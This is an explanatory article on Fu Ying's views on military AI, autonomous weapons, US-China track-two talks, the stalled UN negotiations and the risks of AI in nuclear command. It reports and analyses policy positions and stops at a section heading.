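# Fu Ying on military AI, autonomous weapons and arms-control-style restraint

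## Who Fu Ying is and how she came to military AI

Fu Ying (born 1953) is a Chinese diplomat and former vice foreign minister who now writes and speaks mainly about relations with the United States and the dangers of artificial intelligence. She is the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and from 2019 she helped lead its unofficial talks with American experts on the military use of AI. She thinks a total ban on AI weapons is unachievable. Instead, she wants states to agree on limits and keep human commanders in charge, and she wants Washington and Beijing to begin official talks.

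Fu Ying holds no government post that would let her commit China to limits on military AI. Her views, those of the experts at her centre and those of the Chinese government overlap a good deal but are distinct.

### The terms of the debate

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Some are already in service. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) gives the American Aegis ship-defence system and Israel's Iron Dome as examples of systems that can identify, lock on to and strike a target by themselves, and adds that this mode is usually the last option. Fu Ying mostly uses the wider term *AI-enabled weapon*, which covers any weapon with AI in some function. This includes weapons that a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect, such as a drone whose software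 marks vehicles on a screen while a person decides whether to fire.

*Human control* is the requirement that people make decisions to use force, or can stop them. States disagree on how much control is enough. One might insist that a person approve every strike, while another might accept a commander launching a well-tested weapon into a known area and letting it find its target there.

Distinction and proportionality are rules of the law of war. Distinction means attacking only military targets, and software can break this rule by mistaking a bus for a troop carrier. Proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. This rule is harder to automate because someone has to judge how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, which sensors can't measure.

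*Arms control* means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some way of checking that each side complies. A *norm* is a shared expectation about conduct, which may have no legal force and no inspectors. A *confidence-building measure* is a practical step that makes one side less likely to misread the other, without limiting any weapon. Suppose two navies have AI-guided drones. A treaty that caps the number of drones and lets inspectors count them is arms control. A shared understanding that nobody uses them to attack dams is a norm, and a hotline for explaining that a drone has strayed is a confidence-building measure.

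### A career in Asian diplomacy

Fu Ying joined the Foreign Ministry in 1978 and spent most of her career on Asia. Her official biography, CISS's *FU Ying*, lists work for the United Nations peacekeeping mission in Cambodia, a posting to Indonesia, and ambassadorships to the Philippines from 1998, Australia from 2004 and the United Kingdom from 2007. Between the Philippine and Australian postings, she ran the ministry's Asian department. She was vice foreign minister from 2009 to 2013, responsible first for Europe and then for Asia. She then moved to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, where she chaired the foreign affairs committee and was the congress's spokesperson until 2018, when she became the committee's vice-chair.

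None of the posts listed was in arms control, which the Foreign Ministry handles in a separate department. (Fu Cong, who headed that department from 2018 to 2022 and is now China's ambassador to the United Nations, is a different person.) Her closest work to arms control was on the dispute over North Korea's nuclear programme.

In *The Korean Nuclear Issue*, a Brookings Institution essay, Fu (2017) traces China's part in the dispute to February 2003, when US Secretary of State Colin Powell visited Beijing and asked China to mediate. A month earlier, North Korea had announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from building nuclear weapons. Fu Ying, then director general for Asia, led the Chinese delegation at the Three-Party Talks in Beijing on 23–25 April 2003.

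The talks deadlocked before they formally began. President George W. Bush had forbidden the American team to meet separately with the North Koreans, who would accept nothing else. At a dinner the evening before the opening, Ri Gun, the head of the North Korean team, went over to his American counterpart, James Kelly, and told him that North Korea had already reprocessed spent reactor fuel, a step that yields plutonium for bombs. The next morning the Americans again ruled out a separate meeting, and the North Koreans refused to attend. The Chinese persuaded them to stay, but in practice held separate talks with each delegation.

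The Six-Party Talks, which added South Korea, Japan and Russia, opened that August. Wang Yi, then a vice foreign minister, headed the Chinese team, and Fu Ying attended, according to CISS's *Madam Fu Ying's Retrospective on the Six-Party Talks* (2020). Her essay describes how the hosts set the tables in a hexagon, so that each delegation had its own side, and screened off a corner of the hall with sofas and plants. The North Koreans could have their private talk there "under the same roof", and the Americans could still say that they had not gone into a separate room. The talks continued until 2007, long after she had left for Australia, and produced three joint documents, which the parties never carried out.

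This was crisis diplomacy as well as non-proliferation, the effort to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. China was host and mediator and its own arsenal was not under discussion, so it was not negotiating mutual weapons limits with a rival. The work did expose Fu to a familiar arms-control problem, the question of who moves first. Washington wanted "complete, verifiable and irreversible dismantlement" before it would discuss security guarantees, while Pyongyang wanted both sides to act at the same time. Fu blames the failure on mistrust between the two and on American unwillingness to address North Korea's fears, a Chinese official's reading that places little blame on Beijing. She also credits the talks with keeping the situation under control while they lasted, and her later work on AI repeatedly shows the same faith in keeping adversaries talking.

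### First statements on AI

Fu Ying's public work on AI and security goes back at least to July 2018 and the World Peace Forum, a conference that Tsinghua University hosts in Beijing. Lora Saalman, an American specialist, spoke on three AI panels at the forum and an accompanying conference. She thought the discussions were more than academic because people of Fu Ying's rank were chairing them, according to the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum* (2018). Other foreign analysts were also in China trying to learn what officials there thought. Gregory Allen made four trips in the second half of that year and met diplomats, military AI researchers and company executives. He drew on those meetings for *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security in Washington.

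In April 2019 Fu Ying published an article in Chinese, "A Preliminary Analysis of the Impact of AI on International Relations", in the *Quarterly Journal of International Politics*. CISS issued a study by her on the same subject that year, and later listed its English report *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020), on how AI may change the international order and its norms. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association quoted her work several times in its July 2019 paper, and those quotations give a fair idea of her early views.

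She first argued that discussion should keep to the AI that people already know, built on computing power, algorithms and data, and leave aside possible future systems. She expected a state's technological lead in this kind of AI to quickly become an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield, but she also saw "a great deal of uncertainty" about how far, and in what form, AI would change military affairs. She warned that responses made without a view of the whole might turn out to be "a new Maginot line", as expensive and useless as the French border forts that the German army went around in 1940.

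The two expectations have different implications for restraint. If a lead in AI wins wars, the leading state has every reason to refuse limits. States have some room to agree on limits before any of them is sure of having the lead, though, if nobody yet knows what it is worth.

At the next World Peace Forum, on 9 July 2019, Fu Ying moderated a session on AI and its governance. According to CISS (2019), she spoke about AI in general, saying that its risks cross borders and that countries should therefore look for a way to govern it together. Other speakers discussed weapons. Paul Scharre of CNAS argued that humans should keep control of military decisions. Saalman thought AI could steady a military balance by improving early warning, but could also upset it by feeding arms races. Tom Stefanick of Brookings doubted that AI would change most military systems in the foreseeable future.

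### The dialogue with Brookings

Three months later CISS and Brookings began a *track-two dialogue*, a series of unofficial talks between experts and former officials who do not bind their governments. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen 2020) describes the first three meetings, which each lasted a day and took place in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and, because of the pandemic, online in October 2020. Two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, organised the meetings jointly with CISS and Brookings. Fu Ying's co-author was John Allen (not to be confused with Gregory Allen of CNAS), a retired US Marine general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan and was then president of Brookings. The participants kept the content confidential until December 2020, when Fu Ying and Allen published paired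 essays. Hers made the case for limits instead of a ban.

Allen set out the agenda under four heads:

1. **Off-limits targets.** Do AI-enabled weapons need new rules against striking particular targets, and should some areas be free of AI altogether?
2. **Proportionality and human oversight.** How can the two countries avoid unintended *escalation*, the growth of a clash into a larger or more violent one?
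3. **Off-limits data.** Should there be limits on the data that militaries use to train AI weapons? Should states also agree not to corrupt each other's training data, which could make a system take civilian targets for military ones?
4. **International norm-building.** What part should the United States and China play in it?

Fu Ying uses "proportionality" in two legal senses: the rule about civilian harm, and the principle that a state acting in self-defence should match its force to the seriousness of the attack. The second sense bears most directly on escalation.

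By the end of the third meeting, the two teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly distinction and proportionality, and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and that the talks should continue. Neither side would have had to give up much, since "appropriate" leaves open the hard question of how much oversight or control is enough, and Fu and Allen present these as the experts' views, not necessarily those of their governments. Fu's later essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* gives a more concrete example of the project's aims, a norm against using AI weapons on civilian infrastructure such as nuclear power plants and large dams.

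The teams also found that they might not mean the same thing by the same word, so each side wrote its own glossary. Brookings (2024) published the American one in August 2024 and has extended it twice, most recently in January 2026. CISS published the Chinese one, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Neither side's definitions are official, though both borrow from official papers. Two of the entries show why the glossaries were useful.

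For "autonomous weapons" the Americans took over the Pentagon's definition, a system that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A weapon still counts if an operator can override it. The Chinese experts quoted their government's 2022 working paper instead, which divides such weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. To be unacceptable a weapon must have at least five features:

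- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point in its mission;
- nobody can stop it after activation;
- it kills without regard to conditions or targets;
- it learns and extends its own functions beyond what humans can predict.

A drone that chooses its own targets and has a working recall button is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not among the weapons China would ban.

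The Chinese experts' interpretation of "meaningful human control", by contrast, is stricter than the American one. Under the American entry, operators must make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge that the attack is lawful, and have proper training and a properly tested weapon. A commander could meet all these requirements at the moment of launch. The Chinese experts note that the phrase is not an official military term, and interpret it as human confirmation at critical points in a mission, including just before a strike. Taken literally, that would rule out many of the weapons the Pentagon defines as autonomous. But this is the interpretation of a group of scholars. The Chinese government requires only that "acceptable" weapons remain under human control and that people can intervene at any time.

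The dialogue held its 14th round in Munich on 11–12 February 2026, with more than 40 people from the two teams. According to CISS (2026), they worked on what "loss of control" of an AI system means, how to rank AI risks, misuse by non-state actors, the effect of AI on nuclear and biological security, and ways of aligning AI systems so that people do not lose control of them. The agenda had changed considerably since 2019, when the subject was weapons and their targets. Fu Ying had at first advised leaving future AI out of the discussion, and in *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (Fu, 2019) she called "super smart" AI "a far reach for mankind".

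For most of this time, the two governments held few official talks alongside the unofficial channel. They held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026, their leaders met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a report from the CISS team (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

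Fu Ying's recent appearances have mostly concerned AI safety in general. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she shared a panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that when asked why China had no AI safety institute like those in Britain or the United States, she answered that a new government-supported Chinese AI Safety and Development Network was the equivalent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts the comparison because the network did not appear set up to test advanced models itself and worked more as a coalition to represent China abroad and advise the government. Carnegie also counts Fu Ying among the influential experts who already had strong government and international connections before the network gave them a formal platform.

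Fu's current role in the talks with Brookings is harder to establish. The notice of the February 2026 round names no participants, so it doesn't show whether she took part. Five other people wrote the June 2026 report. In her essay on major-power responsibility, which covers Chinese AI rules as recent as September 2025, Fu calls the project's progress "encouraging" but does not describe any role of her own in the later rounds.

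## Her case for limits on AI weapons instead of a ban

Fu Ying and Allen published paired essays in December 2020 in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. In hers, Fu argued that it "may be more viable" to make AI-enabled weapons comply with existing international law, while countries worked together to reduce the risks, than to seek a total ban. Some experts, she wrote, want a blanket ban on weapons that can identify and kill people by themselves, because no weapon should hold power over human life. She did not dispute the moral point, but she thought countries would struggle to agree on a ban, negotiations would drag on, and AI was developing so fast that "militarization is all but inevitable".

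The experts she describes want to ban weapons that kill people without a human decision, but she calls a different ban hard to achieve, a total ban on "AI weapons" that would also cover weapons only a person can fire. The narrower ban may well be easier to agree on, and she gives no separate reason to think it isn't. The spread of AI through armies also doesn't mean that every kind of AI weapon has to come with it. Armies have used lasers for decades to measure distances and guide bombs, and in 1995 states still banned lasers designed to blind people.

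Fu sometimes presents the inevitability of weaponisation as other people's view. The day after the essays appeared, she told a forum at Tsinghua that "experts think" it is inevitable and that "we need to find an appropriate governance path", according to Zheng's *South China Morning Post* report, *China-US relations*. She also called for an inclusive international committee to work out norms.

### Three dangers

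Fu first worries that an attacker may be unable to contain a strike, because she doubts that AI can reliably observe distinction and proportionality. For example, a commander might send drones to destroy six radar trucks in a port, and the software might mistake a row of refrigerated lorries for more of them. The other government would see an attack on its food supply and retaliate for that, whatever the commander intended.

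Zhu's CISS report on military AI and US–China cooperation, *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* (2021), cites a similar warning from Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield that a machine may kill a civilian who has picked up a gun with no intention of using it. American diplomats, by contrast, have argued at the UN that more precise weapons will kill fewer civilians. Both claims could be true, since recognising a warship at sea is far easier than judging a man's intentions in a market.

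Bad data can do harm before anyone fires a weapon. Machine learning needs a great deal of data, and Fu points out that nobody can yet keep all bias out of it. A rival might also tamper with it. If someone adds photographs of fishing boats labelled as missile boats to the training data, the system may later report a hostile flotilla off the coast, and a commander may send ships to meet it. The outcome is bad even though a human makes every decision, which is the best justification for Fu's broad term "AI-enabled weapon".

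She calls getting people and machines to work together "the ultimate challenge." She lists three ways of building AI: systems that learn by trial and reward, systems that learn patterns from data, and systems that follow rules written by experts. She argues that none of them reproduces human intuition, emotion, responsibility or values. An officer who sees a patrol boat drift over a boundary with smoke coming from its engine might hold fire, while a machine might detect only the crossing. Part of this argument is out of date, because AI systems have much more common sense than they had in 2020. Her point about responsibility still holds, because a drone can't be put on trial, however good its software is.

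Allen shares the concern about systems that fail in unexpected ways and wants more testing and more research into AI that people can understand. He also worries about speed, which Fu's essay leaves out. Zhu describes a war game run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which the United States and China deployed large numbers of unmanned systems in East Asia. Events moved fast and the two sides communicated little. They lost control of the crisis and ended up in a local war.

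### What she would do about them

In her essay, Fu doesn't always distinguish her own proposals from the Chinese team's or from points both teams accepted. The teams agreed that countries should exercise restraint to prevent catastrophic damage. Allen confirms in his essay that they agreed on international law and human oversight. He adds that complying with the law would mean training both the developers and the operators of AI weapons, and holding both responsible.

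Right after reporting the agreement on restraint, Fu writes that states should ban any decision aid that is "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Allen doesn't mention this prohibition, so it is safer to treat it as her own proposal. It would be hard to apply as worded, because no software is aware of responsibility in the way a person is, and a literal reading would outlaw every program that recommends targets. A usable version might require the program to show the commander how many civilians a strike would endanger and how likely it is that the target has been correctly identified.

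Fu also states the rules for training data in her own voice. She wants militaries to collect enough data, obtain it lawfully, label it accurately and check it for tampering. These are mostly quality standards, which would make weapons more reliable without stopping anyone from building them. A minimum quantity might even push armies to gather more data.

According to Fu, the Chinese experts believe countries should accept legal responsibility and take the lead in building norms. She also calls for "a threshold for human involvement". She writes that AI weapons can hardly determine which attacks are "necessary, appropriate and balanced", so human commanders must keep the initiative. Li Bin, who led the Chinese team, wanted designers to build the basic rules of international law into the weapons. According to CISS (2020), Chinese experts also proposed a "traffic light" rule under which AI weapons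 could attack only fully identified military targets and never civilian ones.

The idea of off-limits targets comes from the joint project, and its most concrete form is the norm on nuclear power plants and large dams that Fu describes in her later essay. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already protects both in most circumstances, but the United States has never ratified it, so a shared norm would still be useful. It would also be one of the easier limits to build into a weapon. Dams and power plants are large and don't move, so an army could load their coordinates into every drone it owns instead of relying on software to recognize them.

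### Five grades of autonomy

The Chinese team also proposed grading weapons by how autonomous they are. Fu gives five possible labels, from "semi-automated" to "fully automated", and says grading could help secure the human role, but she doesn't define the grades. The labels resemble the car industry's scale for self-driving. On that scale, a conditionally automated car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over, while a highly automated car doesn't need one within set conditions.

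The table below illustrates the same logic with a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it dives onto a target. The definitions in the table are not the Chinese team's.

| Grade | What the munition does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated | Holds its course and height | Watches the video, picks a target and steers the dive |
| Partially automated | Marks possible rocket launchers and steers its own dive | Picks one and orders the attack |
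| Conditionally automated | Picks a launcher and asks permission to attack | Confirms or refuses; without an answer, it keeps circling |
| Highly automated | Picks a launcher and attacks without asking | Sets the area and time limit beforehand, and can call off the attack |
| Fully automated | Chooses where to search, what to attack and when | Launches it |

Humans no longer decide on each target once a weapon goes from "conditionally" to "highly" automated. Someone still sends the highly automated munition into a certain area to hunt a certain kind of vehicle, but nobody decides to hit a particular vehicle, with whoever is standing next to it.

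When jamming cuts its radio link, the conditionally automated munition keeps circling because it needs a person to confirm the attack. The highly automated one attacks anyway, since nobody can call it off. This difference matters a lot, but it isn't clear from the labels "conditionally automated" and "highly automated".

The grades describe levels of autonomy but don't specify which ones states should forbid. A threshold for human involvement could settle that, for instance by allowing nothing above "conditionally automated", but Fu doesn't say where it should be. A year later, Zhu went a little further, reporting that experts had several schemes for classifying AI weapons and that these generally ruled out both AI in nuclear weapons and machines that evolve by themselves and attack people on their own. Such schemes might still allow a highly automated munition that doesn't learn.

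### The case for a binding ban

Most of those who want a ban don't want to outlaw all military AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those that are unpredictable, such as those that run on machine learning, and to restrict all other autonomous weapons. It put this position to a Chinese audience in *A humanitarian perspective on military AI*, prepared for a 2023 defence forum in Beijing. In *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, Stop Killer Robots describes its goals as a treaty banning killer robots and new law to ensure human control over force.

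Several developing countries argue that it is morally wrong to give machines the power to kill, however good the technology becomes. Fu, by contrast, worries mainly about what AI gets wrong. Thirteen of these countries, including Costa Rica, the Philippines and Nigeria, formed a bloc that also wants clear legal requirements for weapons to be predictable, reliable and explainable.

*致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su, 2023), a CISS report on the coalitions in the UN talks, draws on 21 interviews with delegates to explain why weaker states favour a ban. These states can't keep up with the leading powers in this technology, and they fear that others will test it on them, a fear the Palestinian delegation raised at the UN. The report cites American, British and French nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and a Russian general's statement in 2017 that Russia had tried out more than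 200 weapons in Syria.

Campaigners also say that time is short, because rules are easier to agree on before the weapons are common. Allen makes the same point in support of norms, arguing that armies will be less willing to give anything up as they build AI more deeply into their systems.

Most states now want new law on autonomous weapons, but some of the strongest military powers do not. States have discussed these weapons since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC had asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026, and that in November 2026 Guterres again urged the CCW's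 review conference to move towards "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

A clear majority at the conference backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text changed on the last night. By about two in the morning on 21 November, the majority had conceded so much that the draft only required states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

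The final agreement extends the talks for two more years without committing anyone to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarizes a *Guardian* report in which diplomats accused Russia of deliberate stalling but said the Americans had looked for a compromise, even though Washington remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

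### How her reply holds up

Fu's 2020 forecast of long talks without consensus has proved right so far. Others in the field agree with her about what is feasible. In a lecture at Tsinghua, Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now, according to Yang in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*. But Geiss thought countries broadly agreed on some principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to AI weapons and that humans must control the use of force. Zhu and colleagues thought a new protocol was possible but doubted that it would meet the strict demands for human control. They preferred to start with ethical norms.

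The failure in Geneva is a problem for Fu's alternative too. The draft that Russia refused fell far short of a total ban. It would have allowed for restrictions as well as prohibitions, and for rules that weren't binding. If Russia won't negotiate even on those terms, a less ambitious goal won't by itself bring consensus. Fu could answer that the United States and China should start by themselves, which is roughly what she proposes. The American side said that human control over autonomous weapons had come up in talks between Presidents Trump and Xi that same week.

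Supporters of a ban could avoid the veto by negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, says states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Fu's essay doesn't discuss this option, but her emphasis on the two leading AI powers suggests the objection that a treaty without them would leave out many of the weapons that matter most. Supporters hope such a treaty would stigmatize the weapons enough to restrain even countries that don't join. If they are right, her case against a ban is much weaker.

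Her own account of the dangers also supports the case for a ban. She says that AI weapons can hardly judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, yet she wants them to comply with laws that require this judgment. It seems to follow that nobody should use a weapon that attacks people by itself unless a person can reliably make the judgment before launch. In a crowded city, this rule would come close to the ban the ICRC wants.

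### China's official position

A year after Fu's essay, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a position that resembles hers in several ways. Its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) calls for human control, "tiered and categorized" regulation and self-restraint in research, and does not propose a ban. The resemblance doesn't show that Fu influenced the paper.

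On some points the government asked for more than she did. It wanted countries to try to ensure that people can suspend a weapon at any time, and to restrict the military use of AI data, whereas Fu's rules on data mostly concern its quality. It also asked major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage". When Li Song, China's arms control ambassador, presented the paper in Geneva, he said that great powers in particular should show restraint, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*.

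In 2022 the government did propose a very narrow ban. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) suggests prohibiting "unacceptable" weapons through a legal instrument like the protocol on blinding lasers. The proposal covers only weapons with all five of the features that CISS later quoted in its glossary. The fully automated munition in the table would fall outside the ban if it had a recall button, attacked only rocket launchers, or didn't learn. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features, so the ban would restrict armies very little.

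The two categories leave a gap, since people must be able to suspend an "acceptable" weapon at any time. A munition that attacks only rocket launchers and never learns, but that nobody can recall, fits neither. Even for acceptable weapons, China would let each country decide its own measures.

The ICRC sees "parallels" between China's two categories and its own proposal, but the similarity is in structure. The ICRC would prohibit a weapon that targets people or behaves unpredictably, even if it lacks the other features. Seven European countries, including France and Germany, suggested a simpler test in 2022, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. They would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

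China's position has changed little since. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an irreversible trend and said that weapons should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, China was among the states that supported a new protocol that November or were willing to accept one. China (2025) had also called the CCW's role "irreplaceable". As long as Russia or the United States blocks a protocol there, China can say it is willing to accept one without having to accept any limits.

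Fu and her government differ most clearly on systems that don't fire weapons. In the 2022 paper, China argued that autonomy outside the "killing chain", such as in reconnaissance drones, raises no humanitarian concerns. Two years earlier, Fu had warned that corrupted data could produce false reconnaissance and lead commanders into rash deployments.

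## Nuclear weapons and the lesson she draws from the Cold War

Fu Ying bases her hope that rivals can agree on limits partly on the history of the Cold War. She compared that period with the present on 21 November 2019 at the New Economy Forum in Beijing, in a session on AI with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In the text CISS published from her notes, she said that the United States and the Soviet Union went through many crises, some of which threatened humanity with doom, before arriving at "some kind of arrangement for self-constraint and co-existence". She added that more was at stake now, and asked whether people needed a bigger crisis to find the right path. The Chinese wording makes clear that she hoped they did not.

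Her speech covered the whole relationship between Washington and Beijing, but mostly Chinese AI policy, joint research and the danger of the two economies splitting apart. She did not mention nuclear weapons or military AI. She argued that before the two countries could plan for AI, they had to decide whether to face it together or become enemies. According to CISS, she recalled in Paris in February 2025 that she had given Kissinger and Schmidt a blunter answer in 2019. She had told them that people would find a way to control AI if the United States and China worked together, but that the machines would be more likely to win if countries used advanced AI against each other.

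The history partly supports her. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, and within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But they didn't agree on the first limits on long-range missiles until 1972. By then two conditions existed that a crisis alone would not have created. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missile numbers, and each side had satellites that could count the other's silos.

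Other rivals have had crises without learning much restraint. India and Pakistan have come close to war several times since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In May 2025 they fought for several days, and India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

### A second version of the history

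Fu returned to the Cold War in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. The essay appeared in *Horizons* (Autumn 2025, Issue No. 32), a magazine published by CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade. Much of it discusses *The Age of AI*, a 2021 book by Kissinger, Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Parts of the essay are probably older than the rest. Fu describes a May 2023 meeting between the US government and technology executives as recent, and says Europe is still "advancing" its AI Act, which became law in 2024. But she also covers Chinese rules from September 2025. She could therefore mean either Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's administration when she complains that "the sitting U.S. administration" shows little willingness to discuss AI governance with China.

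This time Fu leaves the crises out of her history of nuclear weapons. In her account, both superpowers raced to build weapons that could annihilate humankind while claiming that this prevented war, and the race kept raising the risk. Years of scholarly debate, to which Kissinger contributed, and long negotiations then produced arms control and ways of verifying it. She thinks it mattered more that the major powers came to agree they had to avoid nuclear war at all costs. The passage sits within a summary of the book, but she doesn't attribute it to anyone, so it reads as her own view.

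If the superpowers learned restraint from fear, talks on AI held before any disaster may achieve little. If they learned it through study and negotiation, experts can usefully start such talks now, as Fu's centre and Brookings did in 2019.

Fu credits Kissinger and his co-authors with warning that combining AI with nuclear or cyber weapons could make those weapons more destructive and easier to obtain, and that nobody could follow AI's reasoning if it began to take part in strategic decisions. They wanted the United States and China to learn each other's red lines and build a framework for military AI more sophisticated than the one for nuclear arms.

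In Fu's summary, they also give a reason why the nuclear precedent may not carry over. Building a missile leaves detectable traces, whereas people can develop an AI program on any networked computer. Fu doesn't dispute this, but she criticizes the book for relying too heavily on Western history and thought and for offering few solutions. Yet her own lesson also comes from Washington and Moscow, and she doesn't discuss how China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, developed its own nuclear policy.

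### How much of this is her own

Fu's own experience of nuclear diplomacy came from the Korean talks, which neither the speech nor the essay mentions. Her Cold War argument is common among people who study military AI. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, by American scholars, recommends confidence-building measures for AI because rivals used them during the Cold War to avoid accidental war.

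Some Chinese scholars think the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is misleading. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University criticize stressing what AI and nuclear technology have in common while overlooking how differently they work and affect the world. They also criticize treating US–China competition as a new Cold War and ignoring everyone else. The second criticism fits Fu better, since she puts most of the responsibility on the United States and China. Even if both countries agreed to every limit she wants, Russia could still ignore those limits.

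The nuclear arrangements Fu admires have also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the US arsenal might be too small now that China is expanding its own. Fu's essay doesn't mention China's build-up. Perry World House doubts that anyone can rebuild the old treaty system among three nuclear "peers", but it thinks agreements on AI in the nuclear field may be easier to reach than most others.

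### What she has said about nuclear command

*Nuclear command and control* is the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Fu does not ask states to keep AI out of it in the 2019 speech, the Paris remarks or the *Horizons* essay. The essay, published a year after Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on human control over nuclear decisions, doesn't mention that agreement.

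Fu writes that it is dangerous to entrust AI with "risk-taking decisions that involve elements of human nature", because AI can't go through the moral reckoning that leads people who have seen suffering to reject war. A decision to launch nuclear missiles is surely one such decision, though she doesn't mention it. The passage also strengthens her 2019 argument, because if frightening crises taught Soviet and American leaders restraint, a machine that can't be frightened would not have learned the same lesson.

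Her centre, CISS, has addressed the subject more directly. *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), a CISS podcast episode recorded at that summer's World Peace Forum, examined whether AI in early-warning systems and command links would steady relations between nuclear powers or cause miscalculation. Fu was not one of the speakers.

### Why AI in nuclear command is dangerous

Warning systems made serious mistakes long before modern AI. In 1983 the Soviet Union's new Oko satellites falsely detected an American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was untested and dismissed the alarm, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This was eleven years after the first missile agreements, so the restraint Fu describes had not removed the danger of accidental war.

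AI might catch some errors like this by checking satellite data against radar faster than people can. But it would have to be extraordinarily reliable. A program that assessed the sensor data once a minute and wrongly detected an attack only one time in a million would still raise a false alarm about every two years. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so all of its alarms to date would have been false, and developers would have to train it on simulations because they have no recordings of a real attack.

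Some countries keep the option of *launch on warning*, firing before the enemy's missiles land. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that this can leave a leader only minutes to decide. Faster analysis could give the leader more of those minutes to think, but it could also speed up the fighting beforehand and leave less time for judgment overall. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options generated by an algorithm. A human would still make the choice, but it would be a worse one if the menu listed three kinds of strike and left out calling the other capital.

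People also tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, a habit called *automation bias*. Petrov doubted Oko because it was new. An officer whose AI system had been right for ten years would have much less reason to doubt it, so a more reliable system's rare mistakes could be more dangerous.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns in a policy brief (Jiang 2026) that hackers could also attack the network itself, compromising nuclear command by breaking into satellites or ground stations. The victim might not be able to tell who did it, and Washington and Beijing already accuse each other of hacking so often that neither is likely to believe a denial.

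AI can also raise nuclear risks from outside the command network. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) include AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons and threats to a country's ability to strike back among the risks they assess. For instance, if American software became very good at finding truck-mounted missiles in satellite images, China might fear losing its missiles to a first strike and feel pressure to use them early.

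In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), Ding Yi and Jiang make the related argument that American military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely. They advise China to build up its own AI-enabled forces while also promoting global rules, but that buildup could feed the arms race they warn about.

### A defence mistaken for an attack

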